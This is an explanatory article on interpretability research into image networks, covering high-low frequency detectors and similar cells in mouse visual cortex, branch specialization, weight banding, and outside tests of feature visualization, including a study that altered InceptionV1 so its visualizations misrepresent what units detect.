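Schubert and colleagues placed each neuron beside its "most similar counterpart" in InceptionV1 but gave no similarity score or rule for choosing it, so the match depends on the reader agreeing that two optimized images look alike. A few chance resemblances would be easy to find among hundreds of neurons, but chance is a weaker explanation for a whole family covering every direction, which the group reported in each network.

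The agreement in depth is less impressive than it looks, because the group defined depth as a layer's index divided by the number of layers, and AlexNet has so few layers that moving one layer changes the figure by more than ten percentage points. The detectors do appear early in all four networks, after those for simple edges and before those for parts of objects.

The weights are stronger evidence. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, factorization again produced one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor, on opposite sides of the window and with nearly symmetrical weights. The evidence for universality in *Zoom In* lacked this comparison of weights, although the comparison covers only one pair of layers in each network.

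All of these networks learned from ImageNet, so their shared training data might explain the similarity. Schubert and colleagues also checked a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places and found what they called approximate candidates for three directions. They expected the detectors to appear with most practical data sets, but thought it possible to invent one where they wouldn't. That seems right, since a network trained on images without blur or varied texture would gain little from them.

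### The search in mouse visual cortex

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had suggested a more demanding test. They wrote that if a feature was first discovered in artificial networks and biologists then found it in a brain, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported cells in mice that resemble these detectors.

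The experiment's purpose was to find out how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding to it, without assuming in advance which changes matter. It did not begin as a study of high-low frequency detectors. On the first day, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, for half a second each, and recorded thousands of neurons in the upper layers of its primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after adjusting for noise. The next day, the researchers showed the mouse new images that they had designed with these networks.

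The design method is close to feature visualization. For each neuron, the researchers optimized an image to produce the highest predicted response. They then made 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible but still excited the neuron, by minimising

L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here r* is the predicted response to the best image, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. An image that reaches 90 per cent of the best response adds nothing to the first term, while one that reaches only 70 per cent adds 0.15/20, or 0.0075. The last term rewards a set whose two most similar images are far apart, and λ sets the weight of this reward. For each neuron, the researchers used the largest λ that kept every image above 85 per cent of the best response.

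In the live mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, a little below the predicted 85. Photographs that were closer to the best image than any of the varied ones produced only 63 per cent of the response to the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerate the particular changes the method found, rather than small changes of any kind.

Many of the neurons divided their receptive field, the part of the visual scene that affects them, into two areas. They needed a fixed pattern in one area but responded to almost any crop of a certain texture in the other. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance and tested it with images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture. In live mice, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied images, whereas images that filled the whole receptive field with texture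 produced 31 per cent.

Covering the textured area of the best image reduced the response to 33 per cent, and covering the fixed area reduced it to 74 per cent.

The link to high-low frequency detectors is the difference in frequency between the two areas. In about 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the textured area had a higher median frequency than the fixed area. The researchers then took photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines and replaced the bird and its background with striped patterns. They varied the width and angle of the stripes separately to find the image that excited each neuron most.

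| Most exciting image | Share of mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary with a difference in frequency only | 39.2% |
| Boundary with a difference in orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary with both differences | 38.3% |
| A single pattern with no boundary | 0.9% |

The best images for more than three-quarters of the neurons thus included a frequency difference. For simulated simple cells, the standard model of neurons that detect brightness edges, 83.3 per cent of the best images had no boundary. In a press release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, one of the senior researchers, called differences in texture or frequency "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background".

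The researchers ran the tests with striped birds only on the model, not on live mice, so the preference for frequency boundaries is a prediction about the mice that nobody has checked directly. The model is a convolutional network, and such networks seem to develop high-low frequency detectors on their own, so it might have exaggerated the resemblance. Several results make this less likely. Simulated simple and complex cells did not show the frequency bias to any meaningful degree after the same training and image design. The two-part images also worked in live animals, and separate recordings with electrodes gave similar measures of invariance.

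The mouse neurons are also more selective than the InceptionV1 detectors. An InceptionV1 detector combines two general signals, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture, and both mostly ignore orientation. Replacing a mouse neuron's texture with one from another neuron reduced its response to 74 per cent, and the low-frequency area needs a specific pattern, not just any smooth surface. Many mouse neurons also respond to differences in orientation. They do not form a distinct family, because their tolerance for variation ranges continuously from near that of simulated simple cells to near that of simulated complex cells.

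Ding and colleagues wrote that the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and suggested that brains and networks may share a way of finding boundaries. That is a fair reading, but the evidence only partly confirms the prediction in *Zoom In*. The researchers found a related feature, common in mouse cortex, through a search that did not specify it beforehand. Sophia Sanborn, who co-authored the mouse study, is among the people Olah and colleagues had thanked for discussing links with neuroscience. This connection between the groups matters less than it would for a study based on matching pictures by eye, because the image design did not depend on any idea of what the neurons should detect.

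Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a data set that combines recordings of a mouse's neurons with an electron-microscope map of the connections between them. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending neuron, with an average increase of 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.14 for pairs that lay close enough to connect but didn't. They did not test whether inputs for fine and smooth texture arrive from opposite sides of the receptive field, as one would expect from the circuit in InceptionV1.

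## Branch specialization and weight banding, April 2021

By early 2021 the group could explain a few dozen of InceptionV1's neurons in detail, but most of the network's structure was still unexplained. In April it published its last two essays, three days apart, both on patterns that span whole layers. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the earlier work to tracing tiny veins and asked whether a network also has something like a heart or a respiratory system. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) compared the layers of a network to types of tissue. Muscle and skin look different at a glance under a microscope, and the weights of a network's last convolutional layer look just as different from those of earlier layers.

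Both discoveries came from looking at many neurons at once. Olah noticed branch specialization after an early version of OpenAI Microscope made it easy to browse a layer, and Ludwig Schubert found weight banding by accident and took it for a bug. The group called both "structural phenomena", along with the rotational symmetry it had found in the curve circuit.

### Nine detectors in one branch

A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and can't use their results until they join. The oldest known example of branch specialization is in AlexNet, whose designers split the first two layers into halves to train the network on two graphics processors. During training, black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one half and detectors of smooth colour in the other, although the two halves had the same design. The AlexNet paper mentions this only for the first layer, and the Distill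 group used feature visualization to show that the division continues in the second. In AlexNet's later branches, the group saw only dozens of small clusters and couldn't be confident that these weren't patterns in noise.

The evidence from InceptionV1 is clearer. The group focused on the 5×5 branch, which has relatively few neurons. In mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons and contains all nine black-and-white versus colour detectors. In mixed3b, it has 96 of 480 neurons and contains all 30 that the group classified as curve-related, including detectors for curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. It also has more than its share of that layer's boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use the same parts as curves. In mixed4a, the branch seemed to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the group gave no count because it had not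 classified the whole layer.

To see how unlikely the mixed3a result would be by chance, suppose that training scattered the nine black-and-white detectors at random over the 256 places in the layer. The first would land in the branch with probability 32/256. If it did, 31 of the remaining 255 places would be in the branch, and so on for all nine:

32/256 × 31/255 × 30/254 × 29/253 × 28/252 × 27/251 × 26/250 × 25/249 × 24/248 ≈ 0.0000000025

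That is about 2.5 in a billion, which the group reported as less than one in a hundred million. The same calculation for the 30 curve-related neurons gives about 2 in 10²³.

The group defined these categories after looking at the neurons, so the numbers are less impressive than they seem. "Curve-related" is a loose label, and a person sorting neurons could be influenced by properties that neurons in one branch share, such as reading the previous layer through the same bottleneck. But a few misjudged cases would not make chance a plausible explanation. If the group had overlooked four black-and-white detectors elsewhere in mixed3a, the branch would hold nine of 13, and the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance would still be only about one in a million.

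A more serious problem is that random scattering is not the only alternative. The 5×5 branch has the largest window, which may be better for detecting a large curve. The group acknowledged this and compared the two layers in response. Mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If window size were the explanation, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does.

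The reply shows that window size alone doesn't determine what a branch contains. Window size could still be part of the explanation, because the curves in mixed3b are larger than those in mixed3a and may need a wide window more. A proper test requires branches with identical windows, as in AlexNet. Later work that applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 also found a less tidy division. Gorton reported that curve features are among the most concentrated in the mixed3b branch, but that many other features seem to be spread across branches.

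### A feedback loop

The group explained specialization as a feedback loop during training. Suppose a network has two branches of two layers each, and by luck the first layer of one branch starts with slightly better colour filters. The second layer of that branch gets no input from the other branch, so training pushes it to build colour features from those filters. Training then improves the filters because the second layer depends on them, and the better filters lead the second layer to build more colour features. A small initial difference can grow this way until the branches are completely specialized.

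The group also reasoned that if an engineer has to cut a network into pieces that can exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features together, since they probably need the same inputs. This fits the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where 32 bottleneck channels supply 96 neurons. Thirty neurons that all need detectors of small curves and lines can share those channels efficiently. The group presented the loop as an intuition and did not measure it during training.

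The same reasoning extends to residual networks, which at first sight have no branches. In these networks each block of layers adds its output to a running total:

output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + …

The blocks of a residual network are usually thought of as sequential, but they are also partly parallel because each one adds its output to a shared sum. The group saw blocks specialize mostly in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, and guessed that a block's exact position matters less in these networks. It expected the shared sum to be unusually polysemantic because so many blocks write to it, and advised researchers to look at the neurons inside the blocks instead.

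### The division in networks without branches

The split between colour and black and white reappeared when the group retrained AlexNet, when it trained other architectures with the first few layers divided in two, and when it trained those networks on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Branches that specialize in curves also seemed to be common, though the group had studied only the one in mixed3b carefully.

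This consistency suggested that branches might expose a division that already exists in ordinary networks. Perhaps the Gabor filters in the first layer of an unbranched network connect mainly to one group of second-layer neurons and the colour detectors to another, with only weak weights linking the two pathways. Branching would then just put each pathway in its own branch.

To test this, the group took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of networks that don't split those layers into branches, ignoring the signs so that inhibition counted as much as excitation. It then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers and ranks them by how much of the table they account for.

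An invented example shows the kind of pattern SVD can detect. Suppose two Gabor filters connect to two line detectors with weights of size 5 and to two colour-region detectors with weights of size 1, while two colour detectors have these weights reversed. The average size is 3, and every entry differs from it by +2 or −2. One pattern reproduces all 16 differences. Each Gabor filter and line detector gets a score of ½, each colour neuron in either layer gets −½, and the difference for any pair is 8 times the product of its two scores. A Gabor filter and a line detector get 8 × ½ × ½ = +2, and a Gabor filter and a colour-region detector get 8 × ½ × (−½) = −2. SVD computes the scores from the weights alone, without labels for which neurons deal with colour.

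In InceptionV1, the strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, whether the model was trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a large collection of scene images. The next pattern seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The group labelled its chart axes "color?" and "frequency?", and the question marks are appropriate because a person had to look at the neurons to interpret the scores.

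The frequency pattern led the group to predict that if a network had more than two branches in its first layer, they would divide by frequency as well as by colour. The group trained a small ImageNet classifier with four branches, which specialized in high-frequency black and white, mid-frequency and mostly black and white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour. This result is the best evidence in the essay, because the prediction came from networks without branches and could easily have failed. However, it applies only to first layers. The group did not check whether an unbranched network keeps its curve neurons similarly separate in later layers, which would be the relevant question for mixed3b.

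### What two neuroscientists made of it

"Branch Specialization" tentatively compares branches with specialized regions of the brain, such as the visual and auditory cortex. Patrick Mineault, who commented on a draft, pointed out a closer match in V2, an early visual area of primates, where one type of stripe responds to orientation or brightness and another contains neurons selective for colour. The essay acknowledges that its authors had no expertise in neuroscience and weren't sure how useful the comparison was.

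The published essay includes a comment by two people with expertise in neuroscience, Matthew Nolan, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, and Ian Hawes, a doctoral student there. Their main example was the brain's two visual streams. The ventral stream helps to identify objects and the dorsal stream represents where they are, yet the small-scale wiring in the two is similar. Neuroscientists still did not know why there are several streams or how they come to differ.

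The experiments suggested to Nolan and Hawes that "no specific instructions are required for branch specialisation to emerge". If so, the critical step in development may be whatever separates the pathways. They thought many of their colleagues would instead assume that each area of the cortex needs its own developmental programme. They proposed that researchers disable units in a branched network and compare the effects with those of switching off neurons in an animal, or imitate the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, which damages specific populations of neurons. They also wondered whether artificial networks would work better if each branch had its own kind of neuron, as brain circuits seem to.

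Their argument fits AlexNet better than InceptionV1, whose designers gave the branches different window sizes. Bakhtiari and colleagues ran a closer test of the visual-stream idea the same year, training a network with parallel pathways on a single objective, as *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialization* (2022) recounts. According to *ReGraph* (2026), the two pathways had similar structures but still developed representations like those of the ventral and dorsal streams, in line with recordings from mouse visual cortex. *ReGraph* adds that the experiment only partly explained the job of each stream.

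### Experiments on smaller networks

Small networks make it easier to test whether identical branches specialize, because researchers can choose the tasks. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop paper, describes networks trained to predict two properties of each 32×32-pixel image of stripes. After training, the researchers set the output of one branch to zero and measured how much the error rose.

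In one design, the network had a convolutional branch and a fully connected branch, in which every input connects to every neuron. Convolution suits finding the stripes' angle, and a fully connected layer suits averaging their colour. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch did all of the angle task and the fully connected branch did all of the colour task. Changing how much each task counted towards the training score made no difference. When the researchers trained on one task alone, the network used only one branch.

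They then gave a network two identical convolutional branches and had it predict the stripes' angle and size. The table shows the average squared error on the angle task.

| Network and training | Whole network | Less important branch removed | More important branch removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, angle and colour together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, angle and size together | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
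| Angle and size, switching task every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Angle and size, switching task every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

Identical branches did specialize, though less completely than different ones. The last two rows show networks trained on one task at a time. When training switched tasks quickly, the branches specialized completely, but when it switched slowly, both branches contributed to both tasks. The researchers suggested that brain regions with many functions might arise similarly, from tasks that an animal meets rarely and in long blocks. But the network that switched every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) was about 12 times worse at the angle task, so the sharing may reflect poor learning rather than an equally good arrangement.

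Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, offered a mathematical reason. They studied networks whose output f(x) is the sum of M identical branches v₁(x) to v_M(x), which differ only in their random starting weights. The gradient for a weight w in branch k, which determines how far training moves that weight, is a product of two parts:

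∂L/∂w = (∂vₖ/∂w) · (∂L/∂f)

The factor ∂L/∂f depends on the error of the whole network and is the same for every branch. The factor ∂vₖ/∂w depends on how strongly this branch responds to changes in its own weight. Suppose the target for an input of 1 is also 1. Branch A currently outputs 0.6, and branch B has a negative total, which its activation function shrinks to −0.005. The network outputs 0.595, so its error is −0.405. If A's slope is 1 and B's is 0.01, A's weight gets a gradient of −0.405 and B's gets about −0.004, so A learns about a hundred times faster. Once A has brought the output to 1, the shared error is zero and B's weight stops changing.

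The same thing happened in larger networks. Brokman and Gilboa trained a classifier with 16 small branches on CIFAR-10. Some branches specialized in particular categories, while others contributed almost nothing for any image. Branches also specialized within categories. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about whole bodies. In networks that generate pictures of faces, separate branches supplied shiny highlights, diffuse light, colour and skin texture. The branches that contributed almost nothing have no obvious counterpart in InceptionV1, which places its branches side by side instead of adding them up, but an early lead grows much as it does in the loop that the Distill group had guessed at.

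Separate modules do not always specialize, however. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, connected two modules of 25 neurons, showed each a handwritten digit, and set a task that required the modules to exchange one bit of information. They varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. A standard measure of separation, Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), has a maximum of 0.5 and is 0.41 when one in ten possible connections is present. At that level the modules had specialized only weakly, and specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections were left.

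Béna and Goodman also found that modules with access to the same inputs specialized less, and specialized mainly when they were too small to handle both digits. The branches of an Inception block share their inputs, but they exchange no information until the block ends, and the 5×5 branch is small. The Distill group had also seen the clearest specialization in branches that make up a small part of their layer, though it thought small branches mainly made the pattern easier to see. InceptionV1 may therefore have been a good place to look for specialization. Researchers who want modules with distinct roles in today's networks often have to encourage specialization, as in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), where groups of neurons compete for each input.

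### Stripes in the last layer

Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. The group found it in neuron after neuron by drawing each neuron's weights as a small coloured picture, using the factorization method from its work on curves. The stripes mean that a neuron's weights change from the top of its window to the bottom but hardly at all from left to right, so the neuron responds to one thing above another, almost regardless of their horizontal position. The pattern appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

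The group suspected that global average pooling caused the banding. *Network In Network*, the 2013 paper that introduced the method, replaced the large fully connected layers at the end of a classifier with an average of each neuron's outputs over all positions. This step has no weights, so it can't overfit by memorizing the training images. It also makes the network less sensitive to shifts of the image, because the average discards where each neuron fired. AlexNet doesn't use global average pooling, and its last convolutional layer feeds into a fully connected layer whose weights vary strongly with height in the image.

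Discarding position can leave the classifier unable to distinguish different pictures. Suppose a 7×7 grid has one neuron for sky and one for grass. A photograph has sky in the top three rows and grass in the bottom four, and an upside-down copy has the reverse order. In both, the sky neuron fires at 21 positions and the grass neuron at 28, so their averages are the same. A neuron with positive weights for sky along the top of its window and for grass along the bottom would fire along the horizon of the upright picture only, and its average would preserve the difference. The group hypothesized that banded neurons do this for many combinations of features, so that some information about vertical position survives the pooling.

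### Retraining to find the cause

For most of the thread, the researchers had explained existing networks. To find out what causes banding, they trained new ones and changed one thing at a time. They began with a simplified network of six groups of convolutions followed by global average pooling. This network reliably produces bands in its last layer, and usually in the two layers before it. They trained it on ImageNet for 90 epochs, then repeated the training with changes to the data or the design. *Weight Banding* is the thread's most experimental essay because it could show what training does under different conditions instead of inferring it from one finished network.

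To rule out a bug, the group rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, and the stripes became vertical. They would have stayed horizontal if a bug had caused them, so the cause lies in the photographs. Most photographs have a clear top and bottom but no consistent left and right.

The group then changed the end of the network. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons on a 7×7 grid, and the final layer has 1,001 outputs, so the number of weights between them depends heavily on the pooling.

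| Before the final layer | Values passed on | Weights in the final layer | Bands in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all positions | 512 | 512,512 | Yes |
| Average along each row only | 7 × 512 = 3,584 | 3,587,584 | No, but clear in the layer before |
| No pooling | 49 × 512 = 25,088 | 25,113,088 | No |

Without pooling, the bands disappeared, which the group considered fairly strong evidence that aggressive pooling causes them. But the final layer then had 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted, so access to position was not the only difference from the original network.

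Averaging along each row preserves vertical position, so under the hypothesis the last layer should no longer need bands. The bands seemed to vanish from that layer, but the layer before it had clear bands, much like those in the original network's last layer. The group called this surprising and did not explain it. If bands exist only to protect information from the final pooling, they should have faded from both layers. Several other changes to the simplified network left the bands in place.

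Finally, the group trained three versions each of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch, one in its ordinary form, one on rotated images and one without the last pooling step. Rotating the images rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling step eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but left VGG19's weights looking much the same. VGG19 is an awkward case for the hypothesis anyway, because its original design ends with ordinary max-pooling, which only halves the grid, followed by three fully connected layers that take input from every remaining position. If a network of that kind also has bands, global average pooling can't be their only cause.

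Outside researchers gave the idea some support a few months later. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network ending in global average pooling to report which cell. The network was right every time, even with 49 cells, which would be impossible if pooling destroyed all information about position. It had learned to use different neurons for different places. When they shuffled the neurons after pooling, accuracy on the 49-cell task fell to 21 per cent, while accuracy at recognizing what the photograph showed fell only from 82 to 70 per cent.

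Islam and colleagues thus showed that a network can carry position through pooling by assigning it to particular neurons, which is what the group thought banding does. But they studied absolute position in the image, while banded neurons encode relative vertical position. They also trained the network specifically to output location, so their main experiment provides little evidence of how much an ordinary classifier needs this information.

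Petrov, Voss and colleagues could not say whether weight banding is good or bad for a network. The bands carry useful information about position, but if that information could reach the end of the network more efficiently, neurons in the last layer might be free to represent other things. "We don't have any recommendation or action to take away from it," they wrote. They noted that early papers on visualizing networks had promised better designs, and that it was unclear whether interpretability had yet produced any significant success of that kind. They took this as a hint of serious limitations in their work and perhaps as a missed opportunity, since useful design advice would have drawn more researchers to the field. They had found a repeatable link between a design decision and the weights that training produces, and they listed follow-up experiments that they had discussed but not run.

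## Outside tests of the thread's methods, 2020 to 2024

The group had labelled many neurons in its catalogue after looking at a feature visualization and some photographs for a few minutes. In October 2020, six months after the catalogue appeared, two outside papers questioned this method. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos of Facebook AI Research argued that interpretability relied too much on pictures and intuition. A group in Tübingen, Germany, measured how much the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do.

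### The demand for claims that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a neuron whether or not the picture is accurate. They cited work by Olah and colleagues as an example of research that relied on visualization or other qualitative evidence. Morcos had earlier led a DeepMind study which found that highly selective neurons were no more important than others.

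They borrowed an example from Huszár to show how an optimized image can mislead. Suppose a neuron responds more strongly the more probable an image is as random static. The most probable image has every pixel at its average value, which makes a plain grey square. Real static almost never looks like that, because some of its thousands of pixels will be far from the average. Feature visualization would therefore return a grey square for a neuron that in practice detects static.

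Leavitt and Morcos showed how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in stages. They began with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function, which no experiment could disprove. Their final version used curves as an example. If a network needs its individual curve neurons, removing one should reduce accuracy on pictures of round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over several neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing any one of them.

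The thread's curve essays meet part of this standard. Both the drawings of curves and angles and the circuit that the group wrote by hand could have contradicted its account of 3b:379. But those tests concern what makes the neurons fire, and the essays do not include the experiment on round objects. The critique therefore applies little to the claim that the neurons detect curves, and more to any assumption that the network depends on them.

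### Predicting a neuron from its pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the Tübingen experiment, which used InceptionV1 and the 2017 method of feature visualization. The researchers showed each participant nine images that strongly excite a neuron and nine that excite it least, then asked which of two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, excites it. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were either feature visualizations or ImageNet photographs, and the researchers had meant the photographs only as a baseline.

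| Experiment and reference images | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, nine exciting and nine unexciting images | 82% | 92% |
| 23 participants, nine exciting and nine unexciting images | 72% | 91% |
| 23 participants, one exciting image only | 64% | 73% |

Participants who saw no reference images performed close to chance, so the visualizations helped. But photographs helped more, and participants answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people.

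In one result that favours the thread, people did about as well on randomly chosen neurons as on ones selected for being easy to interpret. Critics had suspected that researchers published only the clearest visualizations. Many of InceptionV1's neurons evidently respond most strongly to something people can recognise.

The result is a bigger problem for the belief that an optimized image describes a neuron more precisely than photographs do. The group looked at both kinds of picture for its catalogue, so its labels did not depend on visualizations alone. Borowski and colleagues also measured something slightly different from what the thread studied. They averaged a neuron's output over the whole image, while the group's study of 3b:379 used the response at one position.

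Comments from reviewers and audiences prompted a second experiment. It tested whether feature visualization isolates the cause of a neuron's response, which people claimed was its main advantage. In the Brendel Group's web summary of this experiment, the researchers thanked Olah for commenting on the first paper.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excite a neuron and made two copies of each. They covered about a sixth of each copy with a 90×90-pixel square, placed where it reduced the neuron's output most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more. The study recruited 323 crowd workers and compared five kinds of reference image.

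With no reference images, people were right 60 per cent of the time. They reached 67 per cent with feature visualizations, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, mixtures of the two, or photographs blurred except for the important patch. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored about 63 per cent, so people could do nearly as well with a general sense of what matters in a picture as with information about the particular neuron.

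Even the two lead researchers, who designed the task, beat the crowd workers by only one to six percentage points, so a square this large may be too crude to reveal differences between the methods. Zimmermann and colleagues also drew their neurons from the 3×3 and pooling branches, whereas the curve neurons of mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch. The study weakens the claim that feature visualization is good at showing causes in general, and hence the group's first argument about curve neurons. The experiment did not use plain drawings of curves, which were the group's best evidence on causes.

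### Older and newer networks

The thread's members hoped that what they learned from InceptionV1 would apply to other networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images. At least 63 people judged 84 randomly chosen units in each network.

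People scored about 80 per cent on every network when they had photographs as references. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People scored higher with photographs than with feature visualizations on all nine networks.

Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks. The researchers estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. The program compares each new photograph with the exciting and the unexciting reference images and estimates the probability of choosing correctly. Its scores for individual units correlated with human scores at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human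 data allows.

The researchers also tested whether the program could predict people's performance in advance. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the first set and worst on the second. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the program gave lower scores to networks that classified images more accurately.

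That trend is disputed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, published in 2025, used different automatic measures and found that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually harder to interpret. Vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, were also usually harder to interpret.

A more basic problem with the two-photograph test is that people can beat chance without knowing what a unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of a unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Scores should have fallen to 50 per cent, but people scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The unexciting images still allowed them to rule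 out one of the two photographs.

In Zimmermann's 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, but the order reverses when the scores are measured from the new baselines. Colin and colleagues did not run this control on GoogLeNet, so its rank among the nine networks is uncertain. The finding also means a score of 92 per cent overstates how much people learned from the exciting images.

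Colin and colleagues designed a different test in which people click on the part of a new image where they expect a feature to respond. They applied it to six vision transformers, testing features found by sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. A network trained on labelled categories scored 86, where 50 is chance, while four general-purpose networks scored from 71 to 80. DINOv2 had the lowest score, at 71, but in a companion task people were more confident describing its features than those of any other network. This supports Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of understanding.

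### Pictures that can be faked

Robert Geirhos, who led the 2018 study of texture bias, worked with several of the Tübingen researchers to test whether feature visualizations can be trusted. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that its final units responded to photographs as before but produced unrelated visualizations.

The trick depends on the fact that optimized images are easy to tell from photographs. The researchers trained a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization at any stage of its optimization. Suppose that F is the network's feather unit and D its doughnut unit. Two intermediate units combine these with E and a large constant, here 1,000, and a new unit A adds the results:

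B = ReLU(D − 1,000 × E)

C = ReLU(F − 1,000 × (1 − E))

A = B + C

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized image of a doughnut | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Unit A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. When the researchers did this to the whole final layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also made 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce almost identical visualizations, with no loss of accuracy. They did this by adding units that are inactive for every photograph but activate on optimized images, which are a much stronger stimulus.

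Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 that the thread studied, so the trick matters mainly to people who audit networks built by others, and the test of the unaltered network is more relevant here. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that a final unit's visualization caused in each layer with the activity that photographs of the same category, such as a type of cat, caused. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as alike as two photographs from the same category, and 0 meant as alike as photographs from different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

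The researchers concluded that visualizations do not explain how a network processes photographs. This is a fair criticism of visualizations of whole categories, but the researchers checked only the final layer, because the correct answer is known there. Most of the thread's detailed work concerns neurons in the first five layers, which are far fewer steps from the pixels. For the curve neurons, the responses to photographs and drawings agreed with the visualizations. Labels in the middle and late layers are more open to the criticism because such evidence was scarcer there.

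Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what can be learned about a neuron from the images that produce its highest and lowest outputs. If the neuron's output always lies between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network another exists with the same extreme images and very different outputs elsewhere. Such a method also cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's output will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

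This result concerns the worst case and does not measure how often real neurons behave this way. It also applies only to the extreme images, while the curve study sampled every level of activation. Olah and his co-authors had already accepted the general point in 2017, writing that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues, who thanked Olah for discussions, recommended using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods. The thread's checklist for curve neurons follows much the same rule.

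### What the strongest images leave out

Most of the human tests used photographs from the extremes of a neuron's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by using test photographs from less extreme points, such as the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were feature visualizations. The units' activations formed a single smooth distribution, so the drop can't be explained simply by weaker activations belonging to a separate group of images.

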